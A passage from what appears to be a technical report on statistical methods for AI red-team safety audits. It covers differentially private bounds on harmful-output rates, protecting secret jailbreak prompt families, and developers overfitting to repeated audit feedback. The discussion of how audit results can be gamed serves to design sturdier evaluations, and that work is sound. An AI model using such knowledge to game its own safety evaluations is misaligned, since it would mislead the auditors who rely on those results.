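The test is optimal in that no other ε-differentially private test with the same 5% error is more likely to reject the claim when the true rate is lower than claimed. Similarly, for any value above the true rate, no other private 95% bound has a smaller chance of reaching that value. The result assumes independent outcomes with a constant rate and treats the number of prompts as public. It also covers methods that use more than the count, because when outcomes are exchangeable, information about which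 prompts produced the failures doesn't improve a private test.

Computing the bound uses no privacy budget beyond what the count uses. Differential privacy still holds after any further calculation that doesn't use the confidential data again, a property called post-processing. Once the auditor has published the noisy count, n and ε, anyone can compute the 95% bound, a 99% bound, a two-sided interval or a p-value for a regulator's chosen limit. But the auditor must draw the noise only once. Drawing it three times and publishing the lowest count would use more privacy budget and could raise the 95% bound's error rate from 5% to almost 15%.

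Awan and Slavković also cover differential privacy with a small δ, for which they cut off the tails of the noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise can't exceed about 11 in either direction, but the cutoff hardly changes a 95% bound. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) extends the approach to a broader family of privacy definitions and shows how to construct the matching noise for each.

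### When the noisy count is negative

A bound that is wrong exactly 5% of the time must sometimes be wrong even for a perfectly safe model. If the true count is 0 and ε = 1, the noisy count is negative in 27% of releases. A count of −1 gives a bound of 0.88% and a count of −2 gives 0.36%. Both are lower than the 1.0% bound that 300 clean prompts support without noise. At −3 or below, which happens in 3.6% of releases, every rate has a p-value under 5%, so the interval is empty.

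These results don't contradict the 95% guarantee, but no auditor should publish them as evidence of exceptional safety. An auditor can fix the problem by publishing the larger of the computed bound and the bound for a clean test without noise, here 1.0%. This uses only public numbers, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and raising an upper bound can only make it more reliable.

The auditor should still publish the negative count unchanged. Kao and Reiter (2026), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, note that leaving counts unclipped keeps the estimate of the rate unbiased and that the US Census Bureau publishes noisy counts this way. If the auditor replaces negative counts with 0, a reader can no longer tell −2 from 0. The upper bound remains valid, but in this example it rises from 1.0% to 1.4% whenever the noisy count is negative.

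### Bounds after zero failures

The table gives 95% upper bounds for a noisy count of 0. The exact columns use the joint calculation with geometric noise. The simple columns set aside 1 percentage point of the 5% error for the noise, which raises the count by 1 at ε = 3, 4 at ε = 1 and 8 at ε = 0.5.

| Prompts | No privacy | Exact, ε = 3 | Exact, ε = 1 | Exact, ε = 0.5 | Simple, ε = 3 | Simple, ε = 1 | Simple, ε = 0.5 |
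|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.42% | 0.64% | 0.50% | 0.95% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.17% | 0.32% | 0.50% |

At each privacy level, multiplying the bound by the number of prompts gives nearly the same number in every row. Without privacy, this product is about 3.0 failures. The exact method raises it to 3.1 at ε = 3, 4.2 at ε = 1 and 6.4 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 it is almost 25, which makes the bound for 300 prompts 8.2%.

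A larger prompt set therefore doesn't make the privacy noise negligible for a very safe model. At ε = 1, the bound after zero failures is about 1.4 times the ordinary one, whether the auditor has 100 prompts or 3,000. If the count stays at zero, the ordinary uncertainty is only a few failures, so the noise remains large beside it. Awan and Slavković showed that their test becomes as efficient as the ordinary test in large samples, but their result assumes a fixed true rate, so the number of failures grows with the sample and eventually far exceeds the noise. With 60 failures in 3,000 prompts, noise at ε = 1 moves the bound of roughly 2.5% by only about 0.01 percentage points.

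An auditor can use the same formula to plan a test. To support a bound of 1% with no failures, the auditor needs 299 prompts without privacy, 424 at ε = 1 and 640 at ε = 0.5. With the simple construction, the auditor needs about 950 at ε = 1. Even with enough prompts, a test with no failures may not produce the desired bound, because at ε = 1 the noisy count is above 0 in 27% of releases. With 300 prompts at that ε, a noisy count of 1 instead of 0 raises the bound from 1.4% to 1.9%.

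### Approximate and Bayesian intervals

Analysts often use simpler formulas than the exact one. Kao and Reiter compared five two-sided 95% intervals for a rate computed from a noisy proportion. The Wald interval treats the noisy proportion as if it followed a bell curve and adds the noise variance to the sampling variance, giving

p̂(1 − p̂)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

for Laplace noise, where p̂ is the noisy proportion. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve but solves for the rates that would make the noisy proportion unsurprising. Two Bayesian intervals start from a prior distribution for the rate and average over every true count that could lie behind the noisy one. The exact interval follows the logic of Clopper–Pearson, but uses simulation. For each of 1,000 candidate rates, Kao and Reiter simulated 5,000 noisy proportions and checked whether the published one lay in either 2.5% tail.

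They tested sample sizes of 100 and 1,000, true rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and four privacy budgets, with 5,000 runs for each combination. The table shows three of the intervals for 100 observations and a true rate of 10%, with widths in percentage points. The Bayesian interval here starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely.

| ε | Wald coverage | Wald width | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Exact coverage | Exact width |
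|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 57 | 95.5% | 44 | 97.6% | 56 |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 22 | 97.0% | 20 | 97.2% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 16 | 95.2% | 16 | 95.8% | 17 |
| 5 | 92.9% | 12 | 94.3% | 12 | 95.3% | 12 |

At ε = 0.1, about 90% of the Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100% before Kao and Reiter clipped them. With 1,000 observations, the methods hardly differed. At a true rate of 10%, the Bayesian and exact intervals were both about 7 percentage points wide at ε = 0.1 and 4 at ε = 5.

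Kao and Reiter prefer the Bayesian intervals, mainly because they are narrower when the sample is small and the noise is large, but consider the exact interval a defensible alternative. They advise against the Wald and Wilson formulas. They warn that with 100 observations and ε = 0.1, the intervals are too wide to give a useful estimate of the rate.

The study tested no rate below 10%, so it is less helpful for the near-zero rates that matter in safety audits. The Wald formula does much worse at those rates. With 300 prompts, a true rate of 1% and ε = 1, the upper end of the 95% Wald interval falls below the true rate in about 8.5% of releases, instead of the intended 2.5%. The formula calculates the interval's width from the noisy proportion, so the interval is narrowest when noise has pushed that proportion towards zero.

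The Bayesian bound near zero depends heavily on the prior. For 300 prompts and a Laplace-noised count of 0 or less at ε = 1, the uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% bound of 1.6%. The Jeffreys prior, the other one Kao and Reiter tested, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 1.0%. If the true rate is just above 1.0%, the Jeffreys bound is below it in at least 7% of releases. An auditor who promises 95% confidence whatever the true rate should therefore use the exact method, even though the Bayesian intervals did slightly better at higher rates.

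For a single count, the exact calculation has only n + 1 terms, so it doesn't need simulation. Simulation is more useful for complicated releases, such as an average severity computed after clamping extreme values. *Simulation-based, Finite-sample Inference for Privatized Data* (Awan and Wang, 2023) develops a method for such cases that accounts for the bias from clamping and keeps its coverage guarantee despite random error in the simulations.

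### Rates by harm category

Readers of an audit will often want separate rates for categories such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Suppose the auditor's 300 prompts fall into five categories of 60. Even without privacy, the bound for a category with no failures is no tighter than 4.9%. How much privacy loosens the bound depends on what may change when one record changes.

If each prompt's category is public and a replacement prompt must stay in the same category, one change affects only one of the five counts. The auditor can then add noise to each count using the full ε = 1, and a noisy count of 0 gives a bound of 6.9%. If a replacement may belong to a different category, two counts can change, for example when a harmful biological result replaces a harmful cybercrime one. Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, account for such moves between the cells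 of a table by splitting the budget between two counts. Half the budget per count is enough even with the auditor's five categories, because one replacement can change at most two counts. Each count then has ε = 0.5, and the bound for a noisy count of 0 rises to 10.5%.

To be 95% confident that all five bounds hold together, the auditor can compute each at 99% confidence, as with five versions of a system. If every count gets the full ε = 1, the bound after a noisy count of 0 is 10.9%, compared with 7.4% without privacy. A set of 300 prompts is therefore too small for tight private bounds on five categories.

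The auditor may also want one overall rate that weights the categories by how common they are in real use. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (Lin, Bun and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this when each category's sample size is public. The auditor can add noise to each category's rate and then combine the rates, or combine the rates first and add noise to the result. For the second method, Lin and colleagues use half the privacy budget for the overall rate and half for an estimate of its variance.

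In their simulations of 90% intervals with 20 categories and an overall rate of about 10%, the average width was 2.1 points without privacy, 3.3 with noise on the total and 6.7 with noise on every category. Each category had between 72 and 152 observations, and the privacy budget was small, at ρ = 1/152. The order was reversed with a single category and a rate of 50%, where the interval was 22.8 points wide when the whole budget was used for the rate and 29.5 when half was used for the variance. Noise on the total is therefore the better choice for an auditor who has many categories and needs only the overall rate, but it gives readers no rates for individual categories.

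The weights also affect the noise. Changing one outcome moves the overall rate by the category's weight divided by its number of prompts, and the noise must be scaled to the largest such change. If one category accounts for 40% of real use but only 60 of the 300 prompts, the noise on the overall rate is twice as large as it would be with five equal weights. The auditor can avoid this by writing prompts roughly in proportion to the weights.

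Sometimes the category sizes are sensitive too, for instance because they show which threats the auditor takes most seriously. In this case, Lin and colleagues add noise to both the number of failures and the number of prompts in each category. When the privacy budget is split evenly between the two counts, the noise adds two to four times as much variance to the overall rate as it does when the sizes are public.

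Their coverage guarantees hold only as the sample in every category grows. They leave small-sample intervals to future work and expect private versions to need fundamentally different approaches. With 60 prompts and one or two failures per category, the auditor should rely on the exact calculation for each.

A comparison between categories is less certain than either rate. Suppose two categories have 300 prompts each, with noisy counts of 18 and 6 at ε = 1. The first category appears three times as likely to produce harmful output. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) gives an approximate interval for such ratios. For this ratio, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 8.4, compared with 1.2 to 7.5 if the counts had no noise.

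In their formula, each count X adds roughly 1/X to the uncertainty through sampling and σ²/X² through privacy, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 2, privacy adds a third as much variance as sampling when the count is 6, and twice as much when it is 1. Shoham and Ligett conclude that privacy does the most harm where the ordinary statistics were already weak. That is reassuring for large medical studies, but a safety audit of a well-behaved model nearly always falls in that weak range, where the approximation behind their interval is also least reliable.

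## What the privacy guarantee protects, once and over repeated releases

Noise loosens every bound, but it protects facts about individual prompts, such as whether the model failed on one of them. These facts are more exposed when the auditor publishes many figures from the same set of prompts. A single published number can't reveal the text of the prompts, even without noise.

### How much one number can reveal

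A result that can take m different values carries at most log₂(m) bits of information. The auditor's count of harmful outputs lies between 0 and 300, so it carries at most 8.2 bits. A threshold chosen from 100 edges carries at most 6.6 bits. Both are far less than the hundreds of bits in even a 50-word prompt.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a result that limits how much seeing the count can help an observer guess the text of a prompt. Suppose that before the release, no guess has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. An observer who will see the count can prepare a different guess for each of its 301 possible values. The chance that any of these guesses is right is at most 301 in a billion, so seeing the count can't raise the observer's chance above that.

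Dwork and colleagues point out that even a short result can violate differential privacy. One exact number can reveal whether the model failed on a particular prompt, which is a single bit. Differential privacy only weakly limits the total information released. A procedure with budget ε can reveal up to 1.44·ε·n bits about the whole set of n prompts, which is 433 bits for 300 prompts at ε = 1.

Publishing an exact conformal threshold carries a risk that publishing a count does not, because the threshold is the score of one actual output. If the grader gives six decimal places, the threshold can contain almost 20 bits of information, which may be enough to confirm a suspected prompt, though not to reconstruct one. An observer with access to the same model and grader could run a few hundred suspected prompts and look for one with exactly the published score. If the model answers the same way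 each time, a match would be strong evidence that the prompt is in the set. Rounding scores to hundredths removes most of this risk, because many unrelated prompts would then match.

### Where exact figures leak

The differencing attack on exact counts, such as 6 of 300 and then 5 of 299, also works on averages. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine a company of 25 people that advertises an average salary of $500,000. It hires one more person and updates the figure to $505,000, so anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000.

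The auditor could make this mistake with severity scores. Suppose the average is 0.0800 over 300 prompts and 0.0830 after the auditor adds one more. Subtracting the total scores shows that the new output scored 0.98, give or take 0.03 for rounding. If the averages were rounded to two decimal places, the same subtraction would reveal nothing useful. But rounding does not guarantee privacy in general, since a single prompt can still change the rounded average.

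Detailed breakdowns are risky even in a single release. If the auditor reports that all four prompts about one pathogen drew harmful outputs, readers know the result for each prompt. Fioretto and colleagues describe the same failure in k-anonymity, an older method that puts people in groups of at least k who look alike. If all four people in a group have a "Fair" credit score, a reader can learn each person's rating without telling them apart.

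An observer may also know most of the results already. A contributor who wrote and tested 299 of the 300 prompts can subtract those results from the exact count to get the last one. Even then, a count published with differential privacy at ε = 1 can change the contributor's odds about the last prompt by a factor of at most 2.7.

Dwork and Roth give two reasons why publishing exact figures and withholding only the dangerous ones fails to protect confidential data. First, withholding a figure can reveal information. If the auditor withholds a category's result only when every prompt in it drew a harmful output, readers can infer the result from its absence. Second, checking whether a new figure would reveal something when combined with all the earlier ones can be computationally infeasible.

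The privacy risk grows with the number of published figures. Dwork and Roth describe how outsiders can use the published gene frequencies of a group of patients to work out whether a particular person is in the group. Each frequency reveals almost nothing alone, but a study may publish many of them. Exact results by category for dozens of models could similarly reveal that a prompt was in the red-team set, if an observer ran the suspected prompt on the same models and compared its results with the published ones.

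NIST (2023) warns in draft guidelines that adding noise to some statistics doesn't reduce the risk of publishing exact ones beside them. If an auditor publishes a noisy total next to exact counts for every category, the noise protects nothing, because readers can add up the counts to get the exact total.

### Prompts, families and contributors

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. NIST calls this the unit of privacy and considers it in many ways more important than ε. It gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If a record is a single sale, differential privacy hides whether this customer bought 610 lattes or 611. An observer who knows everyone else's purchases can still tell that the customer bought hundreds of lattes.

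Red-team sets have the same problem, because testers often write many variations on one idea. Suppose the auditor's 300 prompts form 15 families of 20, each built around one jailbreak technique. The auditor probably needs to keep the technique secret, rather than the wording of any one prompt.

Suppose all six harmful outputs come from one family, and an observer knows that the other 14 families produced none. The observer considers it equally likely that this family produced six or none. With noise set for ε = 1 per prompt, an observer who picks whichever of 0 and 6 is closer to the published count will be right in about 39 releases out of 40.

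Under a general rule called group privacy, a procedure with budget ε for one record has budget kε for a group of k records. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) states this as a theorem for any ε-differentially private algorithm. With ε = 1, a family of 20 prompts therefore has a budget of 20, which lets an observer's odds grow by a factor of up to 485 million. The noisy count reaches this limit if all 20 results change from harmless to harmful.

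To give the whole family a budget of 1, the auditor must set the noise for a budget of 0.05 per prompt, which makes the noise 20 times larger. The observer then guesses correctly about the six failures only 57% of the time.

Gaussian noise has no advantage for groups. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that the privacy parameter for Gaussian noise, which is inversely proportional to the amount of noise, is also multiplied by k for a group of k. It also proves that its general rule for groups can't be improved. In zCDP, the privacy parameter ρ grows with the square of the group's size, so ρ = 0.5 for one prompt becomes ρ = 200 for a family of 20 prompts.

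The table shows how much privacy protection loosens the bounds for 300 prompts, including a case where five contributors wrote 60 prompts each and the auditor wants to protect everything one person wrote. The bounds use the joint calculation for sampling and geometric noise.

| Unit of protection | Units in the set | Budget for one unit if noise is set for one prompt at ε = 1 | Noise needed for ε = 1 per unit, 95% of the time | Bound, noisy count of 0 | Bound, noisy count of 6 |
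|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 300 | 1 | ±3 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Family of 20 | 15 | 20 | ±60 | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| Contributor of 60 | 5 | 60 | ±180 | 46% | 48% |

These bounds assume that the prompts in a family are independent draws, which is generous. A private threshold is impossible when the guarantee protects whole families, because the exponential mechanism would have to allow for an error of 368 places in a ranking of only 300 scores.

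A common remedy, which NIST describes, is to limit how many records each person contributes. If the auditor keeps only five prompts from each family, the noise falls by a factor of four, but the sample shrinks to 75 prompts and the bound for a noisy count of 0 rises from 15.8% to 17.4%. With one prompt per family, the bound is 25.9%. Writing more prompts per family doesn't help much either, because with 15 families at ε = 1 the bound can't fall below 15.4%, however large the families are.

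The number of families therefore determines what an auditor can prove. Proving a bound of 1% at ε = 1 requires about 240 families of 20 prompts if the guarantee protects whole families, or 424 prompts if it protects single prompts. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the final version of NIST's guidance, recommends protecting everything one person contributed as the default. An auditor with 300 prompts from five specialists can't follow that default and still publish a useful bound. Protecting single prompts is feasible, but the auditor should then state that the guarantee doesn't cover a technique or a writer.

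### What stays visible

Some facts remain public at any ε. The auditor must publish the size of the set, the cut-off and the privacy budget so that readers can compute the bound. If the auditor reports a rate for biological-weapons prompts, everyone learns that the auditor tests for biological weapons.

The release also reveals the general finding, as intended. Suppose 33 of 100 role-play prompts drew harmful outputs. At ε = 1 the noisy count would usually be between 30 and 36, so attackers would learn that role-play works about a third of the time. Differential privacy does not hide statistical knowledge of this kind, such as the link between smoking and cancer, so an auditor who considers the finding dangerous has to withhold it.

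Adding noise to published figures also does not prevent someone from learning the prompts in other ways, such as from the logs of the company that operates the tested model.

### Several models, one set of prompts

An auditor usually runs the same prompts on more than one model. Each prompt then affects every count, and the privacy budgets add up. In NIST's example, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total budget of 1. An auditor's total includes every release based on the same prompts, even one from three years ago.

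With ten models at ε = 0.1 each, a noisy count of 0 from 300 prompts supports only a loose bound of 8.2%. The simple construction, which treats noise and sampling separately, gives about 17%.

The auditor could instead divide the prompts among the models. According to *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021), releases from separate parts of a dataset together use only the largest of their individual privacy budgets, not the sum. Each model's count could then use the full ε = 1, but it would be based on fewer prompts.

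| Models | ε for each model on the shared set | Bound, shared set of 300 | Prompts per model if split | Bound, split set at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4% | 300 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 150 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.4% | 60 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.2% | 30 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 15.8% | 15 | 25.9% |

All the bounds are for a noisy count of 0. Sharing the set is better in every row with more than one model, although both options soon become poor.

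As with harm categories, each part can use the full privacy budget only if the assignment of prompts to parts is public and a replacement prompt stays in the same part. Otherwise, *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* points out, one replacement can affect two parts, and the rule fails.

Ten models and five categories give 50 counts, but each prompt affects only ten of them, so each count can have ε = 0.1 rather than 0.02. A noisy count of 0 in a category of 60 prompts still gives a bound of 40%. If the auditor also breaks the results down by language, each prompt affects a second set of counts, and the privacy budget has to cover both sets.

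Dwork and colleagues restate a known result for adding up budgets less wastefully, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases if the guarantee allows a small δ. With δ = 0.00001 and each release at ε = 0.1, this total is smaller than the simple sum only from the 29th release onward.

Gaussian noise helps much sooner. In zCDP the values of ρ add up, so ten releases with a total of ρ = 0.5, the counterpart of ε = 1, need noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 on each count, compared with about 14 for geometric noise at ε = 0.1. A Gaussian count that rounds to 0 gives a bound of 2.4%, while a geometric count of 0 gives 8.2%. This is probably reason enough for an auditor who plans to test many models to accept the weaker definition.

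The auditor can also replace prompts on a fixed schedule. If the auditor replaces the 30 oldest of the 300 prompts after each release, no prompt is used in more than ten releases. The auditor can then publish at ε = 0.1 indefinitely, and the total ε for each prompt never exceeds 1.

### When the developer reacts to the results

The bounds assume that the model doesn't depend on the prompts that test it. This is no longer true once a developer changes the model after seeing earlier results on the same prompts, even if the developer never sees the prompts themselves.

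Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true harmful-output rate of 2%, and the versions fail on different prompts. There is a 28% chance that at least one version produces no more than one harmful output in 300. An exact count of 1 gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6%, which is below every version's true rate.

If the developer fixes the 20 versions in advance, the auditor can correct for this with stricter confidence levels, as with five versions of a system. The correction is harder when each version depends on earlier results, because it has to cover every version that might have come up. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that with k versions and n examples, the possible error is of order √(log k/n) for versions fixed in advance and can reach order √(k/n) for adaptive ones.

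The counting argument about guesses gives the auditor a valid correction. An exact count can take 301 values, so the developer's second model is one of at most 301 possibilities. The auditor therefore computes its bound with an error probability of 5%/301, which raises the bound after zero failures from 1.0% to 2.9%. For a tenth model, after nine exact counts, the bound is 16.6%.

Coarser answers make the correction much smaller. If the auditor announces only pass or fail, nine verdicts have 512 possible patterns, and the tenth model's bound after zero failures is 3.0%. The auditor can lower the bound further by retiring the set after the first pass. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so ten tests can involve at most ten different models. If passing requires zero failures, the auditor can announce a bound of 1.8% for the model that passes.

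Noise offers another kind of protection. If earlier releases would have looked much the same with any one prompt replaced, a model built in response to them can't be closely fitted to the particular prompts. Wu and colleagues rely on the same stability when they train and calibrate on one dataset. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything the developer saw has a total pure budget of ε, the observed rate of the next model falls short of its true rate by ε or more with probability at most

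3·e^(−ε²n).

With 300 prompts, this probability is 5% at ε = 0.117. The auditor could then add 11.7 percentage points to the observed rate, compared with 7.1 from Hoeffding's inequality on fresh prompts. A more general theorem in the same paper works with exact binomial bounds. After one earlier release at ε = 0.1, it gives a bound of 2.5% for a second model with no failures, slightly better than the 2.9% from counting.

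At ε = 1, however, these theorems give nothing useful for 300 prompts. Noise adequate for privacy may still discourage a developer from chasing small differences, but the auditor can't claim it as a proven correction. Pass-or-fail verdicts support a stronger claim with this many prompts, but they aren't differentially private on their own. An auditor who also wants differential privacy would base the verdict on a noisy count.

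### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for analysts who test many ideas on one holdout set, meaning data reserved for checking results. The analyst can freely examine a separate training set. For each idea, the algorithm compares the average result on the two sets. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with Laplace noise added, which counts as one of B permitted corrections. The algorithm stops answering once all B corrections are used.

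In an audit, the developer's red-team prompts could serve as the training set and the auditor's secret prompts as the holdout. The auditor would confirm the developer's figure if it was about right and correct it otherwise.

The total privacy loss depends on the number of corrections, B, not the number of questions. With noise parameter σ and n holdout examples, it is 2B/(σn). For 300 prompts, one correction and ε = 1, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of about 12.6 prompts, or 4.2 percentage points. This is only slightly less than the noise in ten separate counts, each at ε = 0.1, but it would be no larger for a hundred models.

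The accuracy guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers. With high probability, each answer is within τ of the true average as long as the analyst's training results have been badly wrong fewer than B times. The number of questions can be exponentially large in n.

The theorem, with its constants as printed, requires about a million holdout examples for ten questions, one correction, τ = 10 percentage points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment uses much less noise.

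In that experiment, the researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was more than 63%. With Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than the 4-point threshold. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

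### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solves the narrower problem of keeping a competition's leaderboard accurate, where only the best score so far has to be reported. Its mechanism compares each submission's error with the lowest earlier error and publishes a new figure only if the error has fallen by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure.

This works because a score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times. Most answers repeat the previous one, so there are relatively few possible sequences of answers, and the usual correction for multiple tests can cover them all. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants choose their submissions. No leaderboard can have an error below order √(log(k)/n). With 300 prompts and ten submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 40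 percentage points at 95% confidence, so an auditor would do better with the exact calculation for pass-or-fail verdicts.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the data. It publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They attacked it by submitting random answers to a task with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard scores. They then combined the submissions that happened to score well by majority vote. When the leaderboard published exact scores, this soon produced a submission that looked much better than chance there but was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. With the Ladder, the bias was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest random submission.

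They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition hosted on Kaggle. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The Ladder keeps scores valid but doesn't keep the test set secret. It adds no noise, so an auditor who used it would still publish exact figures that can leak individual results. It also assumes that each participant uses only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This would matter if several developers shared their audit results.

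### Evidence from reused test sets

Researchers have found less overfitting in practice than this theory allows. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem. A later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions used fresh test data from the same sources and found little substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

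Accuracy fell by 3–15% on newly built replications of the CIFAR-10 test set and by 11–14% on those of ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that newer models also did better on the new test sets, even though there had been more time to adapt them to the old ones.

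Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another explanation is that similar models make similar mistakes, so a hundred of them amount to far fewer independent attempts. This probably applies to successive versions of one language model too.

Other explanations don't carry over to a red-team audit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, as in ImageNet, but an audit has only two, harmful and harmless. The ImageNet test set also has 50,000 images. With 300 prompts, chance differences between models are about 13 times larger, so a developer who picks the best-scoring model benefits much more from luck. A developer under pressure to pass an audit may also try harder to exploit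 it than a researcher tuning an image classifier would.

As a safeguard, Kaggle keeps part of the test data for a single final ranking. The auditor could likewise use 200 prompts for repeated feedback and save 100 for one last test. If the final model produces no harmful outputs on those 100, the auditor can publish an exact bound of 3.0%, whatever the developer learned from the other 200.

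## Why red-team prompts may not support the coverage claim

These bounds can fail even when the auditor tests one model on a fresh set of prompts, because every bound relies on the 300 prompts being a random sample from the source that the claim is about. Red-team prompts are rarely a random sample, since people write them to break the model and build on whatever works. Privacy noise restricts how the auditor can deal with this problem, though it doesn't cause it.

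### What a clean test can prove

Kaur, whose paper appeared in July 2026, asks how far a test result should move a reader's belief between two harmful-output rates, such as 1% and half of that. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the reader should multiply the odds of the higher rate p by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

If a reader initially thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, then after 300 clean prompts they should think there is an 18% chance that it is 1%. If the two equally likely rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, they should still think there is a 46% chance that the higher rate is correct.

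Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at p = 1% and 46,049 at p = 0.01%. Kaur compared these numbers with eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts, and concluded that the suites are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Comparing two models is harder still, since detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. AdvBench, with 520, would detect it only 23% of the time. Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so these figures don't measure the quality of the prompts.

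The arithmetic also assumes independent prompts. Kaur adds that, for a safety claim, the prompts must represent the deployment and good behaviour on them must carry over to other wordings of the same request.

### Prompts written to succeed

Kaur tested the first of these conditions by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries on one measure of text similarity, and a second measure gave almost the same gap. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attacks may look more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

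Kaur shows that a bound from hard prompts isn't necessarily a cautious bound for ordinary use, because the harm could be concentrated in requests that users often make but the test almost never includes. If one user request in 1,000 resembles the auditor's prompts, the 3.9% bound limits harmful outputs from those requests to 39 per million requests overall, but it puts no limit on harm from the other 99.9% of requests.

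The set can also misrepresent attacks. Testers who keep only the prompts that broke an earlier model will probably overstate how often typical attacks on that model succeed, and prompts that the developer has already patched against will understate it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the related point that the meaning of an attack success rate depends on the distribution of harmful goals behind the prompts.

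The cleanest remedy is to state the source of the prompts and draw from it at random. The auditor could write a pool of 10,000 prompts, or fix the settings of an automatic prompt generator, and let a random number generator pick the 300. The bound then holds for that pool. The draw uses no privacy budget because it happens before anyone sees a score. But the auditor has to write far more prompts than the test uses, and readers have to judge a secret pool by its description.

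Sometimes the auditor knows how the set differs from the target source. Suppose 30 of the 300 prompts use role-play, but half of real attacks do. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by weighting each score by its prompt's probability under the target source, divided by its probability under the test source. Each role-play score gets a weight of 5, and every other score gets 0.56. If four of the six harmful outputs came from role-play prompts, weighting raises the rate of harmful outputs from 2% to 7.0%.

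The conformal threshold becomes what *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls a weighted quantile, the score at or below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the next prompt's weight, so a single published threshold has to allow for a next prompt with a weight of 5.

Weighting makes these 300 scores only about as informative as 108 unweighted ones, by a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw². It also increases the privacy noise, as with weighted harm categories, here from about ±1 to ±5 percentage points at ε = 1.

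The guarantee also requires the right weights. According to *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), earlier work usually proves coverage at a fixed sample size only when the true weights are known, and its results for estimated weights are generally asymptotic. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) combines weighted thresholds with differential privacy for several parties whose data contain different mixes of labels. For 300 scores from one holder, its main theorem allows coverage to miss the target by 25 percentage points, even if every weight is 1 and no privacy noise is added. The main part of that allowed error grows with the square of the largest weight. An auditor who knows the category weights would do better to bound a weighted rate than to publish a weighted threshold.

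### Testers who build on their successes

A skilled tester tries an approach, reads the response and adjusts, so the resulting prompts aren't independent draws from any distribution. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise warns against treating several responses within one run as repeated trials of the whole procedure.

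If the auditor's 300 prompts came from ten independent campaigns and none succeeded, the 95% bound on the success rate of such campaigns would be 25.9%. With privacy noise at ε = 1 for each campaign, the bound would be 37% if the noisy count were 0.

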